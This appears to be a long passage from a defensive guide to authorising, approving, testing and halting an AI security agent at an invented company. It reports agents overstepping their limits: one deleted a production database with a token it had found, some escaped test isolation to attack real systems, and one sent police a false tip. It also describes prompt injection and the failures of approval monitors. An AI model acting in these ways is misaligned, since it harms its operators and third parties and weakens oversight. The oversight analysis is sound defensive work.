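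Tests of the agent's authorisation should also measure more than blocked attacks. A rule that refused every isolation would block every attack on the agent but leave real intruders on the network. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and that they should also measure wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users.

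### Cases of agents exceeding their task

Four sets of incidents in 2026 show what happens when a limit is missing or fails. Two sets came from tests with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

| Case | Setting | Limit that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Ordinary work | A credential for managing web domains could also delete live data |
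| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Test with certain safeguards off | The agents got past the isolation from the internet |
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed in July | Tests without the usual cyber safeguards | The network was open although the model had been told it was closed |
| Anthropic's October report | Evaluations and internal use | Instructions didn't cover every harmful action, and the agents could reach live websites |

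PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment when a credential failed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data.

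The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its backups, which were on the same volume. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that some rental companies couldn't find the records of customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed the ones it had broken. That list is more text generated by the model and isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted. The account comes mainly from Crane, who blamed the agent's maker and the hosting company. Even so, a token that worked only for domains could not have deleted the database.

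The OpenAI case happened during a test of how well the company's models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test ran in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards disabled to reveal the models' full ability. The agents got out of that environment while trying to solve the test, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

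Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI concluded that security controls have to be independent of each other, so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. The invented company has the same reason to restrict the agent's credentials and network connections separately.

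Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment for Anthropic's security tests connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* adds that the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. It then attacked real systems. Anthropic notes that the models had their safety training but ran without the misuse filters and monitoring it normally adds for customers.

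The invented target sometimes had the same name as a real website, according to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary, and to check the isolation before starting. The company should likewise identify targets by their inventory records, because two machines can share a name.

The October incidents were milder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and accessed public data that normally costs money. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

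Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is better than forbidding more actions, because nobody can think of every harmful thing an agent might do on a website. An agent limited to a short list of permitted connections can't reach the form.

### Which systems the company may authorise

The chief operating officer can authorise action only on systems that the company owns or controls. The company cannot use an internal document to authorise the agent to scan a supplier's server, and it has no special right to enter an attacker's server, even to delete stolen files.

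In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, as well as several ways of causing damage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that someone "exceeds authorized access" by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were entitled to see.

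A port scan by itself may not break this law. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia found that scanning another organisation's network had not caused damage under the Act. But that was one trial court's ruling, and state laws may differ. Going on to try a default password or exploit a flaw carries much greater legal risk, because it is an attempt to gain access.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with the intention of gaining access that they know is unauthorised, even if the attempt fails. Section 3 covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer or are reckless about whether they do. If the company scanned a supplier's factory knowing it didn't have consent, and a controller froze, section 3 could apply even though the company only wanted a list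 of weaknesses.

Both laws predate AI agents and depend on what people knew or intended. A scan that goes out of scope because of a typing error is therefore different from one that managers expected. A company that had seen its agent scan outsiders' systems and left the settings unchanged would find it harder to call the next such scan an accident.

Before the agent scans anything that belongs to someone else, the company should get the owner's written consent that specifies the addresses, dates and types of scan. Ownership isn't always obvious. A supplier may own a machine on the factory floor, and visitors own the phones on the guest Wi-Fi. Cloud providers set their own conditions for testing rented servers, and an address that the company gave up last month may now belong to another customer. The firewall should block the scanner from every address that isn't on the current list of approved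 addresses.

The European Union's AI Act probably doesn't require human oversight of this company's agent. Article 14 requires that people can understand, override and stop an AI system, but only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. High-risk systems include safety components used to operate critical digital infrastructure, manage road traffic, or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, which explains that category, excludes components intended solely for cyber security.

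The answer could change if the company used the agent for something else. Using the sign-in logs to rate staff could bring the agent under the Act, because systems for monitoring and evaluating employees' performance and behaviour can be high-risk. Giving the agent a safety function in the factory's machines could also bring it under the Act. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so the company's lawyers should check the current dates.

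Fatouros and colleagues cite Article 14 as a reason for keeping an audit log, but Article 12 covers logging, and a log alone wouldn't provide the oversight that Article 14 describes.

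## Design the approval step so that it catches errors

The policy decision point can confirm that an alert names the right machine, but in tier 3 a person has to judge whether isolating a file server at 02:10 is worth the disruption. Their approval protects the company only if they notice when a request is wrong.

### How often people stop a dangerous request

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent on coding tasks. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after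 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two figures come from different people.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The gap suggests that people read plans more carefully, though it doesn't prove that they are careless with commands. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and someone may reject a plan just because they want a different result.

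The experiment may underestimate how well the invented company's staff would catch errors. The testers weren't trained network staff, and they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A firewall engineer who would have to repair the damage may read a request more carefully. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with software.

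Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of 290 user reports involved automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### Automation bias among security analysts

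People tend to accept what an automated system suggests and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The company's approval step should therefore require no more clicks or typing to reject a request than to approve it.

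The best evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft study, Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. In it, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw verdicts and explanations from Microsoft's AI agent, including a few that were deliberately made wrong for the study. Others worked without the agent.

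| Agent's wrong verdict | Analysts who saw it and got the email wrong | Unaided analysts who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious" | 54% | 48% |

Seeing a wrong "safe" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss a real attack. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect, so there is no clear sign that analysts simply accepted them. But both groups got about half of these emails wrong.

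A request to isolate a laptop relies on a "malicious" verdict, so reviewers might stop about half of the false alarms, as the company assumed in its cost calculation. The company also assumed that reviewers would stop 90% of the false alarms for the central server, but none of these studies supports a figure that high.

Closing an alert relies on a "safe" verdict. Bono argues that analysts needn't review these verdicts because they mostly agree with the agent. But analysts still caught 54% of the wrong ones, so the argument is mainly about saving time. The company could instead have analysts judge a sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict. They would probably catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, since unaided analysts cleared only 65% of harmless emails, compared with 86% for those who saw the agent's correct verdict.

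Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice, but it isn't always enough. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice. But Bono's analysts were also experts doing a familiar task, with pay that depended partly on accuracy, and wrong "safe" verdicts still misled them.

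Security staff surveyed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried more about relying too much on a language model than about the model making things up. The study leaves a controlled test of analysts under time pressure to future work, so Bono's figures may not hold at 02:10 during an attack.

### Using a model to review requests

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that some actions skip this review, such as reading files and editing those in the current project. For the rest, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes what the tools returned, because an attacker could have planted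 instructions there.

The model reviews actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring on the side of blocking. It then reconsiders only the actions it blocked, reasoning through each one. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage blocked 8.5%, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

The second stage also let more harmful actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. At the invented company, such a reviewer might treat "fix the guest Wi-Fi" as permission to let visitors into the order system.

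In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, or 70.3% counting only those its reviewer examined. The reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to their harder requests. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the system.

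In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It missed 116, and the testers had refused only six of those, so combining the testers' refusals with auto mode would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers refused a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (5%) than of all the dangerous commands (13.6%), so the company can't assume that a person will catch what the software misses.

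Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Most tier 3 actions fit that description. A model-based reviewer could serve as an extra check in tier 2 by refusing actions or sending them to a person. It should never approve a tier 3 action in a person's place.

The reviewer would have to be changed to compare each action with the written authorisation, because the agent often starts from an alert, with no message from a user. Since the reviewer doesn't see what the tools returned, it could judge whether isolating a laptop is authorised, but not whether the laptop is infected.

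### How many requests people can review

Suppose the agent needed approval for everything except reading and routine reports, and made 200 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take ten hours, longer than one analyst's shift. The tiers have to reduce the number of requests that need approval.

| Request | If all need approval | With the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | 110 | 0 |
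| Block an outside address | 45 | 3 |
| Demand a fresh login or end sessions | 20 | 0 |
| Change a firewall rule | 9 | 9 |
| Isolate a machine or disable an account | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else, such as password resets | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 28 |
| Reviewing time | 10 hours | 84 minutes |

The numbers are invented, but the company can count its own requests during a trial. It should also time each review, because bad requests can slow reviewers down. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers judged a set of sign-in alarms. The group whose alarms were 86% false took about 40% longer than the group whose alarms were 50% false, and both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. At the slower pace, the company's 28 requests would take nearly two hours.

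Reviewing fewer requests may be safer than reviewing all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then became steadily less reliable. When the reviewer received every request, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When software sent only the riskiest 64% of requests, 42% did. This result follows largely from Turan's assumption about how people tire, so it doesn't show how many requests a real analyst can handle.

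An attacker could exploit a reviewer's tiredness by triggering dozens of harmless requests before a harmful one. If 30 requests arrived in ten minutes, reviewing them one at a time would take an hour and a half. The company should therefore combine requests that share a cause, while still listing every target.

Fixed rules should decide which requests reach a person. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be persuaded to rate a dangerous request as low-risk.

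Approvers at the company shouldn't have an "always allow" button. One click would move an action from tier 3 to tier 1 without a decision by the chief operating officer, who grants the permissions. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if each covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. The company can add such approvals to its written authorisations.

### What a request should show

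A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it.

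They asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
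| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last design added one sentence connecting the earlier steps to the proposed action, such as that the attachment contained rows from the full invoices. This seemed to work better than the full log, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best design, reviewers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

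The text of a command may also not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command for rebuilding a program that deletes only temporary files in one project but all the source code in another. The paper's system first runs each command in a sealed-off copy, then shows a reviewer what changed. With this system, harm occurred in 6.7% of one set of test tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. The reviewers were models, but a person who sees only the command has the same problem.

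For a firewall change, the request can include the simulation's results. The company can't simulate isolating a server in the same way, but software can list who has used the server in the past week.

At 02:10, the agent isolated five laptops and now wants to isolate a file server. The incident response lead might see this request.

| Part | Request |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Isolate file server 12 through the endpoint software |
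| Who loses access | About 300 people in sales and finance; no factory systems |
| Evidence for an attack | The password-stealing program ran on this server at 02:10 |
| Evidence against | No login to the server from an unfamiliar device |
| Already done | Five laptops isolated; the server's connection to the attacker's address blocked until 03:12 |
| If refused | The block stays, but the server can still reach other machines |
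| Undo plan | Reconnect from the console; applications recover in ten minutes; last tested in March |
| Expires | 02:44 |

Software should fill in these lines from the alert, the inventory and the logs. The agent's explanation can come last, clearly labelled, because planted text may have influenced it. If any detail changes after approval, the agent needs to ask again.

Evidence that an alert may not be an attack gives the approver a reason to stop and think. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested different explanations on 24 people, half of them security analysts. They judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only how confident the AI was, and 82% when they could also open its reasons. But novices sometimes accepted well-written reasons uncritically. The company's requests should replace the agent's confidence with the share of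 similar alerts that have been real.

### Who may approve

The approver has to know what the action could break. A security analyst can judge whether a laptop is infected, but probably doesn't know which programs use a service account, so the application's owner should approve changes to that account. Anyone who asked the agent to do something shouldn't approve the resulting request, because they already want it to go ahead.

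Amazon blamed one outage on a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) rather than on AI, but says it now requires a colleague's review for access to live systems. In March 2026, after other outages, it began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Senior engineers may notice more errors, but they can also become overloaded.

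People may get worse at reviewing an agent's work if they do it all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating the work and making sure people keep practising those skills. At the company, analysts could handle approvals for two hours at a time and spend one shift a week investigating alerts without the agent.

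A second person should approve the most serious actions, such as isolating a server the factory needs or opening the network to new traffic from the internet. If each approver independently misses half of the errors, the two together miss a quarter, but they still miss half if the second trusts the first. At Optus, three reviewers failed to notice the same missing step.

The two approvers should therefore decide without seeing each other's answers, and they should consider different questions. For the factory server, a security analyst would first examine the evidence without the agent's verdict and decide whether the attack is real. A factory engineer would decide whether production can continue without the server. If either says no, the server stays connected.

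### When nobody answers

A request needs a deadline because the evidence may change while it waits. AWS recommends passing unanswered requests to someone else and usually blocking the action if nobody responds in time. Blocking works well for a new firewall opening because the agent can ask again in the morning.

Blocking the action during an attack leaves the machine connected. Until somebody answers, only the temporary block on the attacker's address protects the file server, and the agent can renew that block until 06:12.

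The company could notify the incident response lead at 02:14, phone them at 02:19 and phone a deputy at 02:29. If neither had answered by 02:44, the request would expire, and the agent would check the evidence again before making a new request. This schedule only works if somebody is on call, because with the present median wait of 90 minutes at night, most requests would expire unanswered.

If the lead approves at 02:40, the policy decision point should check the conditions again before it acts. Another staff member may already have removed the malicious program or used the console to isolate the server.

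### Test the approvers with planted requests

To repeat Anthropic's experiment, the company can plant one wrong request a day among the real ones its staff review. Realistic errors include a server with a similar name, an alert about a different machine, or an undo plan that relies on an expired backup. The policy decision point must block the test request even if someone approves it. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, and the company should pause them during a serious attack.

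Each test takes about three minutes of staff time. If approvers caught 15 of 30 tests in a month, their true rate could be between about a third and two-thirds. That range is narrow enough to show whether the step is close to the 90% the company assumed for the central server. But a single analyst with five tests could do badly by chance, so the company should use the results to improve requests and workloads, not to rank people.

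Planted requests may also keep approvers alert by making errors less rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites research in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. Approvers may learn to recognise the tests, so the company should keep changing the planted errors, using ones from real incidents and near misses.

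### Should people review outcomes instead?

People are poor at approving single actions, so some argue that they should stop doing it. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the network equipment company Extreme Networks says people should instead check outcomes and whether the system stayed within its limits. In the executive's example, an agent repairs a faulty network policy at 2 am, and a person reads a summary of the changes in the morning.

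Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

Reviewing outcomes makes sense for tiers 1 and 2, where a mistake is small or easy to undo. It doesn't work for an action that stops the factory within minutes, because the damage is done before the reviewer sees it the next morning. Some bad outcomes, such as the guest Wi-Fi mistake, are also invisible. The same executive describes a second agent that also fixed the fault but made three broader changes that nobody noticed, because the logs recorded only part of what happened.

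For tier 3, a person could approve a whole plan instead of each step. For example, if moving an application to a new server required four firewall changes, an engineer could review all four with their simulated result, then approve or reject them in one decision. If the engineer approved, the policy decision point would allow only those four changes, in that order, and stop the agent if a test failed.

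## Test the agent, then widen or withdraw its permissions

The company's tiers are based on guesses about how often the agent is wrong. The company can replace those guesses with measurements by testing the agent in stages, starting with old records and ending with live actions taken without human approval. Published tests show which mistakes to look for, but they can't supply the agent's error rate at this company.

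### How accurate agents are in published tests

Results vary widely for alert triage, the task of deciding whether an alert needs a person's attention. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 triage cases from two collections. GPT-5 judged 98% of cases correctly in one collection and 97% in the other, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96% and 89% correctly.

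*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with an older model, GPT-4.1. The researchers replayed four days of network records and gave the agent 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agent missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common methods was used to organise its work.

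The two studies differed in the task as well as the models. Jajodia and colleagues supplied a file of relevant network traffic with each alert, while the agents in the later study had to search the logs for evidence. When a search found nothing, the agents often took that as a sign that nothing was wrong, though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or server. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did.

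Having the agent review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and judge the dispute. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, it missed 3% of the attack alerts, sent 18% of all alerts to analysts and cost about 11 cents an alert. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scan, and the new system missed four of the other five. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they included the alerts for an attacker gaining extra privileges, which matter more to a defender than website scans.

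Investigating a whole incident is harder. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) asked agents 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, which the agents had to answer by tracing evidence through 57 tables of logs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.606 out of 1, including partial credit for finding intermediate clues. Its score ranged from 0.49 on one attack to 0.83 on another, so a buyer who tested it on a single incident could have badly misjudged its overall performance.

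In *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), models correctly answered 23% to 34% of questions about malware and 43% to 53% of questions about reports on attackers. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked every correct option and no wrong ones. All 11 models failed a test by the security vendor Simbian of threat hunting, where an agent searches for attacks without an alert to start from. SecurityBrief reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as much evidence as Gemini 3 Flash, at about 100 times the cost.

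Newer models have replaced most of these and may do better. There is less evidence on repairing network faults. The STRATUS repair agents succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier ones, but that ratio doesn't show how often their repairs fail. Ghanem describes a 2025 US government competition in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for most of them. Neither result gives an error rate for firewall changes, so the company will have to measure its own.

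### Why a benchmark score is not the company's error rate

An agent can score well overall and still miss many attacks. Most of the alerts in the GPT-4.1 test were harmless, so the best of the five common designs judged about 93% of all alerts correctly even though it missed 40% of the attacks.

A benchmark also leaves out what is normal on a particular network. An administrator's login at 3 am may be suspicious at one company and part of weekly maintenance at another. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts stay ambiguous until the agent knows what an account is for or what work someone has approved.

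Some scores are too high because the model was trained on the answers. Jajodia and colleagues took their 25 longer investigations from online training sites with published solutions, then reworded them to make memorised answers less useful. Ghanem cites a model for finding flaws in code whose score on a popular test fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples.

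The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent evaluations. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Public scores can still help the company reject a weak product before it spends months on a trial.

### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company records | What ends the stage |
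|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigate past incidents using copied logs | Its verdicts and requests, compared with the known answers | It handles each type of incident that the permission covers, and planted text triggers no harmful request |
| Shadow mode | Read live data and record what it would have done | Its proposed actions, what staff did and what later proved true | Four weeks, with an explanation for every disagreement |
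| Approval | Act after a person agrees | Every request, including refused ones, and the time needed to undo each action | One quarter and 40 separate cases without an error |
| Alone within limits | Act and notify a person | Every action and its outcome | The expiry date or a demotion |

For the replay, the agent should see only information that existed when the alert arrived. A ticket's closing note, for example, would reveal the answer. Because a model's output varies, the company should run each incident several times but count those runs as one case.

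The replay must have no connection to live systems. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment in July 2026 found that agents took actions involving real people or organisations in 19 instances across ten test runs.

The attacker in a replayed log can't react to the agent. If the agent isolates a laptop at 02:11, the attacker in the log still uses that laptop at 02:15. Replay therefore tests the agent's first decision better than its later ones.

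In shadow mode, the agent's credentials allow only reading. Staff make their own decision before they see the agent's, because its mistakes could otherwise influence the record that the company uses to judge it. When the two decisions differ, another person should investigate. That person should also check some cases where the decisions match, since both may be wrong.

Another AI model could do some of this checking, but it may share the agent's blind spots. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the agent's mistakes that the checker misses by the share of mistakes from an independent source that it misses. A result of 1 suggests that the checker fails independently of the agent. If the checker missed 30% of the agent's mistakes but only 10% of those that staff had planted, the result would be 3, and the company should find a different checker.

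*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a similar gradual introduction in a working security operations centre. Two researchers first used their AI assistant for their own triage work and revised it until they were comfortable relying on it to close tickets. Experienced analysts then used it voluntarily for four months and could ignore its advice. Voluntary use helps win trust, but it makes accuracy hard to measure because analysts may not have used the assistant on the hardest tickets. The invented company should test its agent on every case of the relevant type.

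Shadow mode can't show whether the help desk can release a laptop at night, because the agent never isolates one. The approval stage tests this. It also produces the record used to decide on promotion, which must include the requests that analysts refused. If an analyst stops a wrong isolation, the agent has still made a mistake that nobody would stop in tier 2.

### How many clean cases are enough

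Suppose each isolation has the same chance p of being wrong, and the cases are independent. The chance of n isolations without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

After 40 isolations without an error, the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is still 7.5%. To lower the bound to 1%, the company would need 300 isolations without an error. The agent's true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but the company can't prove that from the record.

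Small tests are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a triage agent that judged all six of its test alerts correctly, and concludes that such agents can miss fewer attacks without raising more false alarms. But by the exact formula, six correct answers out of six are consistent with an error rate of up to 39%.

The company planned to let the agent isolate laptops without human review once it had been accurate for one quarter. The company expects about 180 requests a quarter to isolate a machine or disable an account. If 40 of those are high-confidence requests to isolate laptops, it would take nearly two years to accumulate 300 of them.

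For laptops, it doesn't need to wait that long. A wrong isolation costs about $500, so an error rate of 7.5% would cost $37.50 per isolation on average, far less than the likely cost of delay in a real case. Even ten clean cases would satisfy the cost rule. The rest of the quarter is useful mainly for finding faults in the notifications, the limits and the procedure for releasing a laptop.

For the central server, acting at once made sense only if at least 88% of the alerts were real. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate would therefore have to be 12% or lower, which takes 25 cases without a false alarm. If the company considered isolating such a server twice a quarter, collecting those cases would take more than three years, and it would still know little about rare mistakes that damage equipment. "One accurate quarter" is therefore a poor general rule. Each authorisation should state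 how many cases are needed, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

The cases must also be separate. If the 40 laptops belonged to only 16 incidents, the cautious count is 16, and the bound rises to about 19%. A clean record of isolating laptops doesn't count towards permission to disable accounts, because the agent relies on different evidence for that.

Closing alerts produces cases much faster, about 110 a day. But even if staff investigate 300 closed alerts and find no attacks, up to 1% of closed alerts could still be attacks, which is about one a day. To measure how many attacks the agent misses, the company has to give it known attacks. If it catches all of 60 varied attacks, its miss rate for attacks like those is probably below 5%.

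### What a clean record leaves out

The 3/n rule applies only if future cases resemble past ones. If something happens once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that it won't happen in a given quarter. The agent could pass its trial without encountering the annual audit, a factory restart or a real ransomware attack.

Attackers can also choose cases that the trial didn't cover. An agent that has completed 300 isolations without a mistake might still accept a false diagnosis planted in a log, as the website repair agents did. The company should hire testers to attack the agent at every stage, using different methods each time.

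An agent with a good record can perform badly after its model is replaced. Tsegai and colleagues ran their improved system with five other models on 300 alerts. The share of attacks it caught ranged from 9% to 100%, and the model that caught them all was wrong about more than a third of the alerts it escalated. A model with 9 billion parameters, a rough measure of size, did better overall than models with 70 billion and 120 billion, so the company can't assume that a larger or newer model will make its agent safer.

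### Rules for promotion and demotion

Only the chief operating officer may widen the agent's permission to isolate laptops. Anyone on duty may narrow it, because narrowing it needlessly causes delays, while widening it needlessly could cause irreversible damage.

The company has decided that after two false isolations in a quarter, the agent will again need human approval before each isolation. The policy decision point should make this change automatically as soon as staff record the second false isolation. The next table shows how well the rule separates good agents from bad ones over 40 independent isolations.

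| True error rate | Chance of a clean quarter | Chance of at least two false isolations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 6% |
| 5% | 13% | 60% |
| 10% | 1% | 92% |

The rule usually catches a bad agent within a quarter and seldom demotes a good one, but it would work less well with more cases. If the agent made 200 isolations in a quarter, the rule would demote it 60% of the time even with an error rate of 1%. At that volume, the company should base demotion on the error rate instead of a fixed number of errors.

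Some events justify demoting the agent after a single case, however accurate it has been, because they are signs that a safeguard has failed. They include an action triggered by planted text, a change that doesn't appear in the log, and an isolation that staff can't reverse.

The company's current rule for laptops blocks every request after its expiry date, 30 June. A better rule would then send each request to a person, so the agent can still help while the chief operating officer reviews its record. Renewing a permission without reviewing the record would defeat the purpose of the expiry date.

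After a model update, the actions it affects should require human approval again until the new version has passed the replay and a period in shadow mode. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require each new version of their decision program to catch a minimum share of known attacks before it goes live. Their design also lets engineers run an experimental version in shadow mode alongside the current one.

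Staff should look at every case where the old and new versions differ, because two versions with the same totals can still disagree on individual cases. In the test with 300 alerts, one of the replacement models had the same number of hits and misses as GPT-4.1, but the two disagreed on two alerts.

The company should apply the same procedure to changes in the agent's instructions, its tools and the software that produces its alerts. It should also ask its provider for a fixed version of the model and notice of any change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend being able to return to a version known to work. If the provider has withdrawn that version, staff and playbooks will have to take over.

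### How to halt the agent

Demotion changes one permission, but if somebody has taken control of the agent, the company needs to stop it completely. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August 2026 to make sure they can halt agents immediately, including by restricting their network access and communication with the model.

The fastest step is to have the policy decision point refuse every request. Staff should then revoke the credentials of all four of the agent's identities. Waiting for them to expire would take up to five minutes, long enough for a program to make hundreds of changes if the policy decision point had also failed. Next, staff should cut the connections between the agent, the gateway and the model. They should keep a copy of the agent's memory and logs, which may show how the problem began.

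Actions the agent has started may continue after it stops. A scan runs inside the scanner, and a script may still be running on a laptop. A pending request could also take effect if a manager approves it after the halt. Staff have to cancel each of these separately, along with any tasks the agent has handed to other agents.

Halting the agent can also help an attacker, because the agent's blocks on outside addresses expire after an hour unless it renews them. Staff therefore need a list of current blocks and when each one ends.

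Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a switch that returns their whole system to basic rule-based logging in less than a minute. At the invented company, somebody would first have to notice the problem, which might take 90 minutes at night. Until then, the limits on laptops, accounts and blocks have to contain the damage. The on-duty analyst should be able to use the switch without asking permission, and the agent should have no access to it. Ghanem argues that people must keep this last resort because every automatic check inside the system may have failed.

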